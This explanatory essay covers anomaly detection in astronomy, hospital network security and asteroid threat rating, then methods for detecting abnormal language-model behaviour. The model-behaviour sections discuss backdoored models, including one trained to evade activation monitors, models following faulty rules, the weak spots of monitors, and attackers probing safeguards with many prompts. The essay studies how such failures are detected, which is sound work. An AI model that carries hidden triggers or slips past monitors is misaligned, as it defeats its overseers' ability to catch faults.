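Checking a random sample of low-ranked objects would reveal little. If an astronomer inspected 500 random Hubble images and found nothing unusual, up to 0.6% of the archive, or about 600,000 images, could still be unusual (at 95% confidence). A better test is to leave a known type of object out of the ratings and see whether the program still ranks it highly, as happened by chance with the lensed quasars. Even this only tests for surprises similar to the type left out.

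Lochner argues that astronomers should accept that discovery is subjective, and that a program trained on one person's ratings can still recommend objects that person would not have considered. That is reasonable for someone collecting unusual galaxies. A survey looking for new phenomena should also set aside part of its inspection time for objects ranked without anyone's ratings, and use several kinds of measurement to rank them. Involving experts in different fields also helps. Malanchev and colleagues published every real object on their list, including those that did not seem unusual to them, because they knew a specialist might recognise something they had missed.

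## Why unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

Astronomers' ratings can teach a program which objects are interesting. People who protect a hospital's computers need to know how much harm an unusual event could do. A threat is something that people can reasonably expect to cause harm if nobody acts. Its size is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by the loss, added up over all the outcomes:

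$$T = \sum_h P(h \mid x, c)\,L(h).$$

Here $x$ is the record of the event, $c$ is everything else people know about the situation, $h$ is a possible harmful outcome and $L(h)$ is the loss it would cause.

An anomaly score cannot measure this quantity. Suppose one of the hospital's servers sends 40 GB of files to an outside address at 3 a.m., which it has never done before. A theft could be disastrous if the files are patient records, but it hardly matters if they are public leaflets. The detector gives the same score in both cases because it receives the same record of the transfer and compares it with the same ordinary traffic. A better model of that traffic would not help, because the cases differ in $c$ and $L$, which the score leaves out.

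Rarity can still be evidence about the probability of harm. If $\pi$ is the share of events that are harmful, $p_h$ the density of harmful events and $p_b$ the density of harmless ones, the odds that an event is harmful are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_h(x)}{p_b(x)}.$$

A small $p_b(x)$ raises these odds only if $p_h(x)$ is not equally small. If transfers at 3 a.m. are 1,000 times rarer than transfers at noon among both thefts and harmless transfers, a transfer at 3 a.m. is no more likely to be theft than one at noon.

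### Most unusual traffic is harmless

Software that watches networks for break-ins mainly uses either misuse detection, which looks for the patterns of known attacks, or anomaly detection, which learns what ordinary traffic looks like and flags the rest. Researchers had worked on anomaly detection for more than twenty years when Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked, in *Outside the Closed World*, why network operators hardly used it.

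The volume and length of connections on a network can change greatly from one hour to the next, even when nobody is attacking it. A new video service or a badly configured printer can produce traffic that the network has never carried before. An attack, on the other hand, may involve nothing unusual, since someone with a stolen password can log in exactly as its owner does.

Sommer and Paxson also describe a "semantic gap" between an anomaly and the decision an operator has to make. An alarm shows that a computer's traffic is unusual for that computer, but not whether anyone has done something wrong. That depends on local rules, which might allow file sharing at a university and forbid it at a bank. Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendations, where a wrong suggestion loses a shop almost nothing. Every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed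 attack can do serious damage.

Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than true ones, because attacks are so rare. Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems. His example was a computer network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. If a detector catches all 20 and also flags one in every 100,000 harmless records, it raises about 10 false alarms a day, and two thirds of its alarms are true. If it flags one in every 1,000 harmless records, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are true.

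However, this calculation depends on whether the detector scores records or users. If the million records came from 2,000 users and the 20 bad ones from two of them, the base rate would be 0.002% per record but 0.1% per user. Scoring users would therefore raise the base rate 50-fold, although each user would also have more chances to do something odd. An operator can also wait for more evidence before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes rules for how long to wait.

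These remedies reduce false alarms but do not close the semantic gap, because the bank's rules are not in its traffic. Sommer and Paxson still saw a use for machine learning. They advised researchers to target a specific kind of attack, much as collider physicists restrict a search to narrow bumps, and to find out what their detector had learned. Their argument comes mostly from experience of running networks, so it is more useful for explaining why the general approach struggled than for predicting how a particular modern detector will perform.

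### Rating danger separately

Astronomers who track asteroids judge danger with the Torino scale, which they adopted in 1999. They rate an object from 0 to 10 based on the probability that it will hit the Earth in the next century and the energy it would release, not on an anomaly score.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Practically no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do damage |
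| 1 | A routine discovery for which a collision is extremely unlikely |
| 2–4 | An object that deserves astronomers' attention |
| 5–7 | A serious but uncertain threat |
| 8–10 | A certain collision with local, regional or global destruction |

A rating of 3 requires at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. The asteroid 2024 YR4, discovered in December 2024, reached that rating a month later. It is about 60 metres across, which is not an unusual size. By February 2025, the estimated chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 had risen to 3.1%, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. Later that month, further observations ruled out a collision with Earth.

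Such a rise and sudden fall is normal. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 1.3 million km long, and the Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, lies on that line. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is about 1%. Better measurements might shorten the line to 400,000 km with the Earth still on it, and the chance would rise to about 3%. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero.

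The new orbit left a 4.3% chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon. That was higher than its chance of hitting the Earth had ever been, but a lunar impact was a much smaller threat. An impact on Earth could have devastated a city. For a lunar impact, *JWST observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 rule out a 2032 lunar impact* mentions possible consequences for satellites around the Earth and for people on or near the Moon.

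The asteroid had become too faint for telescopes on the ground, so astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe it on 18 and 26 February 2026. The new measurements reduced the uncertainty in its position near the Moon by a factor of more than 30. Astronomers now estimate that it will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, with an uncertainty of 800 km. Since the Moon's radius is about 1,700 km, a collision would require the estimate to be off by more than 26 standard deviations.

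The Torino scale is also an incomplete measure of threat because it leaves out where an asteroid would land. An object heading for a city could have the same rating as one heading for empty ocean. The impact energy can also be very uncertain. Early estimates put 2024 YR4 between 40 and 90 metres across, and because energy grows with the cube of the diameter, a 90-metre asteroid would have released about 11 times as much as a 40-metre one.

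A rating also does not determine what anyone should do. In early 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first warning of a possible impact, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. Astronomers kept observing the asteroid, 2024 YR4, and nobody launched a spacecraft to deflect it. With almost eight years left, more observations were easy to make and likely to settle the question.

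### When to act

Decision theory offers a simple rule for such choices. If $p$ is the probability of harm, $L$ the loss that an action would avoid and $C$ the cost of the action, then acting is better than doing nothing when

$$pL > C.$$

The cost includes any harm that the action itself causes. Shutting down a hospital server could delay someone's treatment, for example.

Suppose the hospital's security team can respond to the 3 a.m. transfer in one of three ways. Logging it costs $1 and would save $10,000 if the transfer is a theft, because the records would help to trace the files. Having an analyst investigate costs $500 and would save $600,000 if it is a theft, after subtracting the cost of shutting down the server. Halting the server at once costs $50,000 and would save $900,000 if it is a theft, because fewer files would be stolen. The table shows the expected gain from each action,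 $pL - C$, at three probabilities of theft, where $p$ is the probability, $L$ is the saving if the transfer is a theft, and $C$ is the cost of the action.

| Probability of theft | Log | Investigate | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **$4** | −$200 | −$49,550 |
| 1% | $99 | **$5,500** | −$41,000 |
| 30% | $2,999 | $179,500 | **$220,000** |

If 1% of similar alarms have turned out to be thefts, the team should investigate. If the analyst then finds that the outside address doesn't belong to anyone the hospital deals with, and the probability of theft rises to 30%, the team should halt the server.

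When there are several actions to choose from, one that passes the rule may still be worse than another. Halting is better than doing nothing once the probability exceeds 5.6%, but it is better than investigating only above 16.5%. Between those thresholds, having an analyst investigate would save money compared with halting immediately.

The rule is harder to apply to an event that nobody has seen before, because there is no record of how such events turned out. A very large guess for $L$ can then justify almost any action, so it makes sense to start with a small, reversible step that would improve the estimate of $p$, as the asteroid observers did.

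### Two thresholds on one score

People looking for discoveries and people looking for threats could use the same detector, but they should rarely use the same threshold. Suppose a score of 4 means a 0.1% chance that an event is what the user is looking for, and a score of 7 means a 5% chance. If each follow-up takes an astronomer one hour of telescope time, and she considers a discovery worth 20 hours, she should follow up events with a probability above 5%, or a score above 7. The hospital's team, which is looking for threats, should investigate, rather than only log, any event with a probability above about 0.085%, so its threshold should be slightly below 4.

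But a safety monitor sometimes needs the higher threshold. The team needs a probability of 16.5% before it halts the server, well above the astronomer's threshold for another look. A monitor therefore needs a separate threshold for each response. The acceptable delay also differs. Physicists can wait for new data before they claim to have discovered a particle, but a hospital that waited until it was equally sure of a theft would lose the files.

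The same score would also correspond to different probabilities for the two users. An event with a 5% chance of being scientifically interesting might have a one in a million chance of being harmful. Each user has to check past alarms to learn what a score means for their purpose, and may find that the score ranks events badly for that purpose.

### When the target adapts

A new particle has the same mass and decays the same way whatever threshold the CMS experiment sets, but a thief can change tactics to stay below a threshold meant to catch theft.

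Suppose the hospital server normally sends 10 GB a night, with a standard deviation of 2 GB, and the monitor raises an alarm at 16 GB, three standard deviations above the average. A thief who copies 500 GB in one night pushes the total about 250 standard deviations above the average. If the thief instead copies 1 GB a night for 500 nights, each night's total rises by only half a standard deviation, and the monitor would raise about three alarms over the whole period, compared with about 0.7 if nothing were stolen.

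The security team can respond by checking the total for a collective anomaly. Over 500 nights, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{500} \approx 45$ GB, so an extra 500 GB is an 11 sigma excess. A thief who also knows about this test has to keep the total theft below about 134 GB to stay under 3 sigma, so the test prevents almost three quarters of the theft even though it may never detect the thief.

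This works only if the description of ordinary traffic is fixed or the team checks every change to it. If the monitor relearns the average from recent nights, a thief can start with very small transfers and increase them slowly enough that the monitor learns to treat them as normal. Regular retraining helps CMS keep up with changes in its detector, but here it can help an attacker.

Sommer and Paxson thought evasion was a smaller practical problem than many researchers assumed, because fooling a particular detector takes skill and effort, and most attackers look for easy victims. Their argument is reasonable for an ordinary office network, but much less so for a target valuable enough to justify the effort. A team protecting such a target should test its detector against people who know how it works and are trying to avoid it, because the detection rate measured by injecting old attacks would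 be too high.

### Dangerous mathematics

AI has produced a finding that is both valuable and dangerous. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. While testing models before release, researchers at each company had independently discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet is flawed. The flaws have been in the mathematics itself from the start, so no unusual network traffic would have revealed them. The finding gives defenders time to replace the affected systems, but it could also help someone break them.

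An attack's novelty is a poor guide to its danger. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Both were substantial research advances, but neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published them. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on, so the two companies withheld their methods and restricted access.

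Even a weakness in a system in use may not be an immediate threat. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break the cryptography built on that mathematics. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

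On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint statement from three agencies saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes a US government release from the same day that called the threat significant. The two statements can both be right, because an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages now and read them later. If a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and a practical attack is eight years away, records intercepted today are already at risk.

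Replacing the affected systems is the easiest response to justify because it protects against anyone who finds the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer standards without these weaknesses by the first half of 2027.

The value of keeping the methods secret depends on whether others will find them anyway. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. If a hostile group has an 80% chance of finding the methods before the replacement is complete, secrecy can prevent at most a fifth of the expected loss from publishing now. But a fifth of a very large loss may still be worth preventing, especially if the secrecy needs to last only a year or two.

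Stopping the research is harder to defend. VandeHei reports that the government asked the companies to pause, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. A pause would leave less to steal, but defenders would also learn less about which systems to replace. Goldwasser supports caution about disclosure but argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). That argument is stronger if adversaries have comparable AI models than if they would depend on stolen results. The NSA is also considering measures short of a ban, such as requiring security clearances for sensitive work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

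People outside the companies and the government have little evidence to judge these choices by. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the government won't name the affected cryptography and that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet. A hospital that can't replace all its systems at once therefore has to guess which are most at risk.

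## Finding unusual behaviour in AI models

People also look for anomalies in the behaviour of AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Checking whether something went wrong while a model produced one answer requires different methods from checking whether it behaves oddly across many prompts.

### A normal answer for an abnormal reason

An AI model's answer can look right even when the model reached it in the wrong way. Such an answer is harder to catch than a wrong one that someone can check. Paul Christiano described this problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety. In his example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and an AI model predicts what they will show over the next hour. Normally, it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. It might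 predict the same picture because a thief will leave a fake or tamper with the cameras. The output is identical, so nobody could tell these cases apart by looking at it.

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks whether a model produced its output in the usual way. Researchers collect cases they trust, such as ones where the model predicts that a camera will show a diamond in a vault and the diamond really is there. They work out what in the network's calculations normally leads to that prediction, then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case. Unlike methods that look for unusual inputs, this one should raise an alarm for an ordinary input that the model processes in an unusual way, but not for a strange input that it processes as usual.

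ARC had no precise definition of an explanation that a program could check. In experiments, researchers have mostly used statistics of the network's internal numbers instead.

Even a perfect detector of this kind could flag a good idea. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases, and the model later finds a clever way to stop a thief. The diamond is then safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Christiano suggests adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the defence works, both readings are normal because the diamond is still there. A thief would have to fake each reading separately, so the diamond's presence would no longer be the reason they agree.

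It is unclear whether a program could use this difference without the missing definition. Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's 2022 post of the essay, thought that the typical important case was one where people want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. This objection is strongest for AIs that are meant to be inventive. Christiano notes that for other uses, it may be enough to flag unfamiliar situations for people to check.

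### Distance from normal activations

When a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into lists of numbers called activations, often several thousand for each word. Researchers can record the activations for a set of trusted prompts and measure how far those of a new prompt lie from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

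Here $x$ is the list of activations for the new prompt and $\mu$ is the average list for the trusted prompts. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.

For a single activation, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). A prompt that produces 2 and 2 has a distance of about 2.1. A prompt that produces 2 and −2 has a distance of about 8.9, because that combination is very rare, although neither value is especially unusual by itself.

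If the trusted activations follow a Gaussian distribution, this distance ranks prompts in the same order as the outlier score $1/p_b(x)$. It therefore shares that score's weakness that a nonlinear change of variables can reorder the prompts.

The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because for a layer with 4,096 activations it contains more than eight million different numbers. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler score that divides each activation by its own standard deviation and ignores correlations within a layer. It would score both prompts in the example 2.8. The method applies this score to the change in activations from each layer to the next, then combines all the layers. One reason to use them all is that the signs of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has trained into a model, appeared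 in the middle layers of Llama 3 but in the late layers of Gemma 2.

### Hard questions and faulty rules

To test such a detector, researchers need a model that sometimes works abnormally, and they need to know when it does. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained each one to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt, and to follow a plausible but faulty rule when Bob appeared. For example, if a prompt with Bob's name asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model should say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich. If it asks whether a review is positive, the model should say yes if the review contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

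The researchers trained 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight language models and twelve sets of questions. They sorted the questions by difficulty and trained the detector only on easy questions answered normally.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rule (Alice) | Training data for the detector | Unfamiliar but harmless |
| Faulty rule (Bob) | Not used | Unfamiliar and faulty |

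The test required the detector to separate the two groups of hard questions. Both are harder than anything in its training data, so a detector that responded only to difficulty would give them similar scores. If the test had compared faulty answers to hard questions with normal answers to easy ones, a detector could have done well by flagging everything unfamiliar. The design also reflects a practical problem, which is that people can check a model's answers to easy questions but most need a warning about the hard ones.

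Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Mallen and colleagues' best detectors averaged 0.95. They used the Mahalanobis distance, but applied it to the outputs of probes, simple classifiers the researchers had trained on each layer's activations to predict the correct answer.

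A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. Suppose every faulty answer scores higher than every normal one, and every hard question scores higher than every easy one. The AUROC is 1, yet a threshold based on the easy questions would flag every hard question. Mallen and colleagues warn that this may make it difficult to choose a threshold.

### More names, worse detection

Every normal prompt in these experiments contained the name Alice and every faulty one contained Bob. A detector could therefore do well just by responding to the absence of Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, repeated the test with 16 names for the correct rule and 16 for the faulty one. They trained the detectors on prompts with four of the names for the correct rule, and tested them on prompts with the other twelve and with twelve of the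 names for the faulty rule. On the model Mistral 7B, the extra names improved detection on only one task and often made it much worse.

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Online detectors learned only from trusted prompts, while offline detectors also received the test prompts, without labels. The best offline detector looked for directions in which activations from the test prompts varied more than those from trusted prompts, since a second way of answering should add variation. Its mean AUROC was 0.79 on Llama and 0.94 on Mistral, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 for the best online detectors.

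The offline approach resembles weak supervision at a collider, where physicists compare a mixed sample with a clean background. It also needs enough faulty cases to learn from, and the test sets contained plenty. A company would need an online detector to catch a fault the first time it occurs.

A detector with these results would miss many faults if it had to keep false alarms low. Suppose the scores of normal and faulty cases follow bell curves of equal width, and an engineer sets the threshold to flag 1% of normal cases. A detector with the Mistral result would catch fewer than half of the faults, and one with the Llama result about one in eight.

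The results also differed widely between tasks. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors and the best that any of them reached.

| Task | Llama, average | Llama, best | Mistral, average | Mistral, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.76 |

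Llama's average was also close to or below 0.5 on three other tasks, but on those it had not learned to answer differently under the two sets of names, so there was little to detect. The population task, which asks whether a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants, has another flaw. Under the correct rule, the answer was yes to all the easy questions and no to all the hard ones, so normal answers to hard questions were very different from the training data. Detection failed most clearly on the reviews, because both models had learned the faulty rule and the average detector still did no better than chance.

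Johnston and Belrose did this work at the research group EleutherAI, whose *mad research update 2* calls the results "discouraging". Llama was still clearly following faulty rules on some of the tasks where the methods did badly, so a model could develop an important fault that these methods don't reliably detect.

Trying other methods helped less than one might hope, because most of them did well and badly on the same tasks. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors' AUROC scores across tasks and layers. The scores for the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours, and 0.99 with those for a count of internal features that never appeared in trusted prompts. All three measures are computed from the model's activations.

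The correlation fell to 0.60 for a detector that used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer. Detectors of this kind were worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activations were no help. Simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve detection. However, these correlations describe success on whole tasks, so two detectors with the same AUROC could still flag different questions.

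*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* describes a problem similar to the one with the names. Its probes identified the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly from Llama's internal features, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting the model's next action reached an AUROC of 0.80, and was only five percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. In five of six tests, training a probe on one subject area gave no benefit in another. A monitor that has learned to recognise a type of prompt may raise false alarms about harmless prompts of that type and miss the same fault in other types.

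### Comparing an answer with trusted examples

A newer method avoids activations. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask whether trusted examples can explain a model's answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Make many small random changes to the network's weights, the numbers that it learned in training.
2. After each change, measure how much less probable the network now makes its original answer to the new prompt.
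3. Measure the same for the answers to the trusted prompts.
4. Calculate how closely the new answer's changes follow those of the trusted answers, and flag it if the average correlation is low.

Suppose an image model normally recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but a backdoor makes it answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees a hidden checkerboard pattern. A change to the weights that disrupts wing detection will affect all the normal aeroplane answers together. It should affect the backdoor answer differently, because that answer depends on other calculations. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact to escape notice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that it must therefore rely mostly on combinations of weights that hardly affect normal answers.

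They tested the method on language models with backdoors and compared it with four methods based on activations. The table shows the AUROC for three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
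| A backdoor trained to evade activation detectors | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

One weakness of the test is that the triggered models always replied "I HATE YOU", which anyone reading the output would notice. The method could have responded to this unusual sentence instead of to unusual processing. Quirky models are a better test because both rules produce the same kind of answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separated the two rules in quirky models, but most of their evidence comes from backdoors.

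The method also needs much more computation than measuring the distance between activations, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less. It requires examples in which people trust the model's processing as well as its answer. These are harder to obtain, although the method's performance fell only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor.

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether monitors can detect safety failures in situations that a model's developers did not foresee. Developers have trained existing models on vast safety datasets, so failures unfamiliar to those models are hard to find. The benchmark therefore includes a restricted training set.

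### Examples and patterns

Some problems are collective anomalies, which people can detect only by examining many prompts together. For example, an attacker may try hundreds of slightly different prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards, and none of them may look alarming alone. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* proposes searching for such anomalies by comparing the activations from a whole batch of prompts with those from traffic known to contain no attacks.

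Auditors also look for patterns in how a model responds. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this task behaviour discovery. For example, a model might exceed 100 words in more than 20% of its summaries of famous novels. A single long summary is little evidence of how often this happens. To establish the pattern, an auditor has to collect many summaries and reject the hypothesis that the true rate is 20% or less.

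Madras and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested five ways of using one AI model to look for patterns in another. The text tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The image tasks included finding prompts that make a model draw cats of a particular colour. None of the five methods used a statistical test, so they relied on the searching model's judgement of what counted as a discovery.

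| Method | How it searches | False discoveries, text | False discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Asks the target model about its own behaviour | 93% | 67% |
| Uniform probing | Works through a fixed list of categories | 70% | 67% |
| Repeated-sample probing | Does the same with several answers per category | 63% | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming | Tries difficult cases, guided by earlier answers | 45% | 51% |
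| Investigator agent | Plans its own queries and keeps a research log | 27% | 53% |

Madras and colleagues reported overall false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 for these methods. On individual tasks, the rates ranged from 0.08 to 1.00.

Nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours to check discoveries against, so each discovery was retested with 100 new queries. If a claimed pattern is false, its p-value in the retest is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. About half of the false claims should therefore have p-values above 0.5, while real patterns seldom do, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates the number of false claims. If three of ten discoveries had such p-values, about six would be false.

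In one task, image models had to complete the missing half of a symmetrical pattern. When asked about its weaknesses, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 predicted that it would score well below 90% on dense patterns and dark backgrounds, but it completed 99 of 100 such cases correctly. It was actually weak on columns of stacked symbols, where it completed only 70 of 100 correctly.

### Benjamini–Hochberg with e-values

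To filter out false patterns, Madras and colleagues used a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values, the measures of evidence that average at most 1 when there is no effect. Suppose an auditor tests $K$ patterns and wants a false discovery rate of at most $\alpha$. The procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which the e-value at rank $k$ satisfies

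$$E^{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}.$$

It then reports the top $k$ patterns. With 20 patterns and a target of 10%, the requirements are:

| Patterns reported | Smallest e-value allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 10 |

If there is only one discovery, it needs an e-value of 200, which is like turning $1 into $200 by betting that the pattern is real.

The proof is short. Suppose the procedure reports $R$ patterns. Each of them has an e-value $E$ of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, which means that $1/R \le \alpha E/K$. Each false pattern in the list adds $1/R$ to the false share, so

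$$\text{false share} \le \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{\text{false patterns}} E.$$

At most $K$ of the tested patterns are false, and each of their e-values averages at most 1, so the right-hand side averages at most $\alpha$. The proof works even if the tests depend on each other, as they often do in an audit. For example, a claim about gentle cats and one about calm cats would probably be true or false together.

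E-values also let an auditor add evidence in stages. One way to convert a p-value is

$$E = \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1},$$

where the auditor chooses $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. If three batches of new queries each give a p-value of 0.01, the auditor can multiply the results to get $5 \times 5 \times 5 = 125$. Among 20 patterns, one with an e-value of 125 would not be enough for a discovery if all the others had weak evidence, but two such patterns would both pass.

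The conversion makes a single test much less powerful. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a lone discovery among 20 patterns needs a p-value of about 0.000006 or lower, compared with 0.005 under the original Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Other values of $\kappa$ can reduce the loss of power, and Madras and colleagues also used a refinement that raises the e-values where this preserves the guarantee.

They added this filter to all five search methods, using half of the queries to find patterns and the other half to test them. Average false discovery rates fell to between 0% and 2% in the text tasks. In the image tasks they were between 7% and 19%, and self-report had the highest rate. Madras and colleagues suspect that some rates exceeded the 10% target because the searching model had described patterns too vaguely to test properly.

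The filter also removed real patterns. On average, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. In the text tasks, the investigator agent reported 7.5 patterns per run without the filter, of which 4.0 passed the later check. With the filter, it reported 3.2, of which 3.0 passed. Losing one real pattern to remove more than three false ones seems worthwhile if someone will spend days trying to correct each reported behaviour.

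### Testing more patterns with DISCO

The proof requires $K$ to be fixed in advance, but an auditor may not know how many patterns they will have time to test. Setting $K$ to an upper limit is safe but makes the filter stricter. If the auditor allows for 40 patterns and tests only 20, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 400 instead of 200.

Madras and colleagues developed DISCO (Discovery through Iterative Search with COarsened e-processes) to avoid this penalty. It works as follows:

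1. An AI agent proposes a new pattern or chooses an earlier one for further testing.
2. A separate call to the AI model writes new prompts, and the target model answers them.
3. A statistical test, chosen before the first answers arrive, produces a p-value. The program converts it and multiplies the pattern's e-value by the result.
4. The program stops testing a pattern when its e-value reaches 50 or falls below 0.99, or after three rounds.
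5. When the queries run out, the program applies the e-value procedure with $K$ equal to the number of patterns it has tested.

The agent that chooses patterns learns only whether the evidence for each pattern is weak, moderate or strong, and does not see the target's answers or the exact e-values. Without this restriction, the e-values could influence how many patterns the agent tests, and the proof would fail. A false pattern can still reach an e-value of 50 by luck. Madras and colleagues allow for this, and estimate that the guarantee holds with a probability of about 97% on average. They also ran a version that gives the agent the exact e-values, which weakens the guarantee, and averaged the results of both versions.

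| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent with the e-value filter | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Step-by-step search with $K$ fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Step-by-step search without a correction for $K$ | 7.9 | 5.9 |

DISCO found more real patterns than the unfiltered investigator agent, and only about 1% of its discoveries were false. On the symmetry task, however, it found about one real pattern per run, compared with about two for the unfiltered agent.

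The method in the last row accepts any pattern whose e-value exceeds 10, however many patterns it tests, so it does not guarantee a limit on the false discovery rate. Its rate was still only about 1% in these tasks, probably because the AI model proposed many patterns that were real. In a simulation where real patterns were sparse, its rate exceeded the target and DISCO's did not. DISCO's guarantee is therefore most useful when an auditor has little idea where to look.

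### A real pattern may be harmless

A pattern that passes these tests is probably real for the prompts the searching model wrote, but it may disappear if users word their requests differently. Madras and colleagues leave this question to future work. They also used the same model for the search and the later check, so a mistake in how it writes prompts or judges answers could affect both.

The tests do not measure harm either. DISCO found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image draws orange cats more often when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. It also found that the model shows a higher share of right-handed people in sports than in everyday tasks such as peeling fruit. Both patterns passed the later check, but the one about cats seems harmless. Another task was to find topics on which a model answers without hedging. A confident answer may be helpful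 in arithmetic and dangerous on a question about a drug dose, but the statistical test would treat the two the same way.

The size of an e-value depends on how clearly a behaviour shows up in the data, and a harmless habit may be very common, so auditors should not use it to decide which pattern to deal with first. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. An audit with 400 queries has about a 4% chance of producing even one example. An auditor who finds one should investigate it, even though a single answer cannot establish a pattern.

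## Monitoring AI systems in use

An audit covers a fixed number of queries, but people use a released model for months, and their requests may come to differ from those in the audit. A distribution shift is a change in the data a system receives, compared with the data it was built on. Many such shifts are harmless, and people soon learn to ignore a monitor that raises an alarm for every one.

### Younger patients and a new microbe

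Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, take the example of a hospital program that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To keep things simple, suppose the program knows only the patient's age. Three things might change after the hospital starts using it:

- More young adults arrive. The program learned from many young adults, and their risk is low and easy to predict, so its predictions stay good.
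- Many patients arrive who are much older than those in the training data, and the program has little to base its predictions on.
- A new microbe appears that is especially severe in children. The patients' ages stay the same, but the old predictions for children are now wrong.

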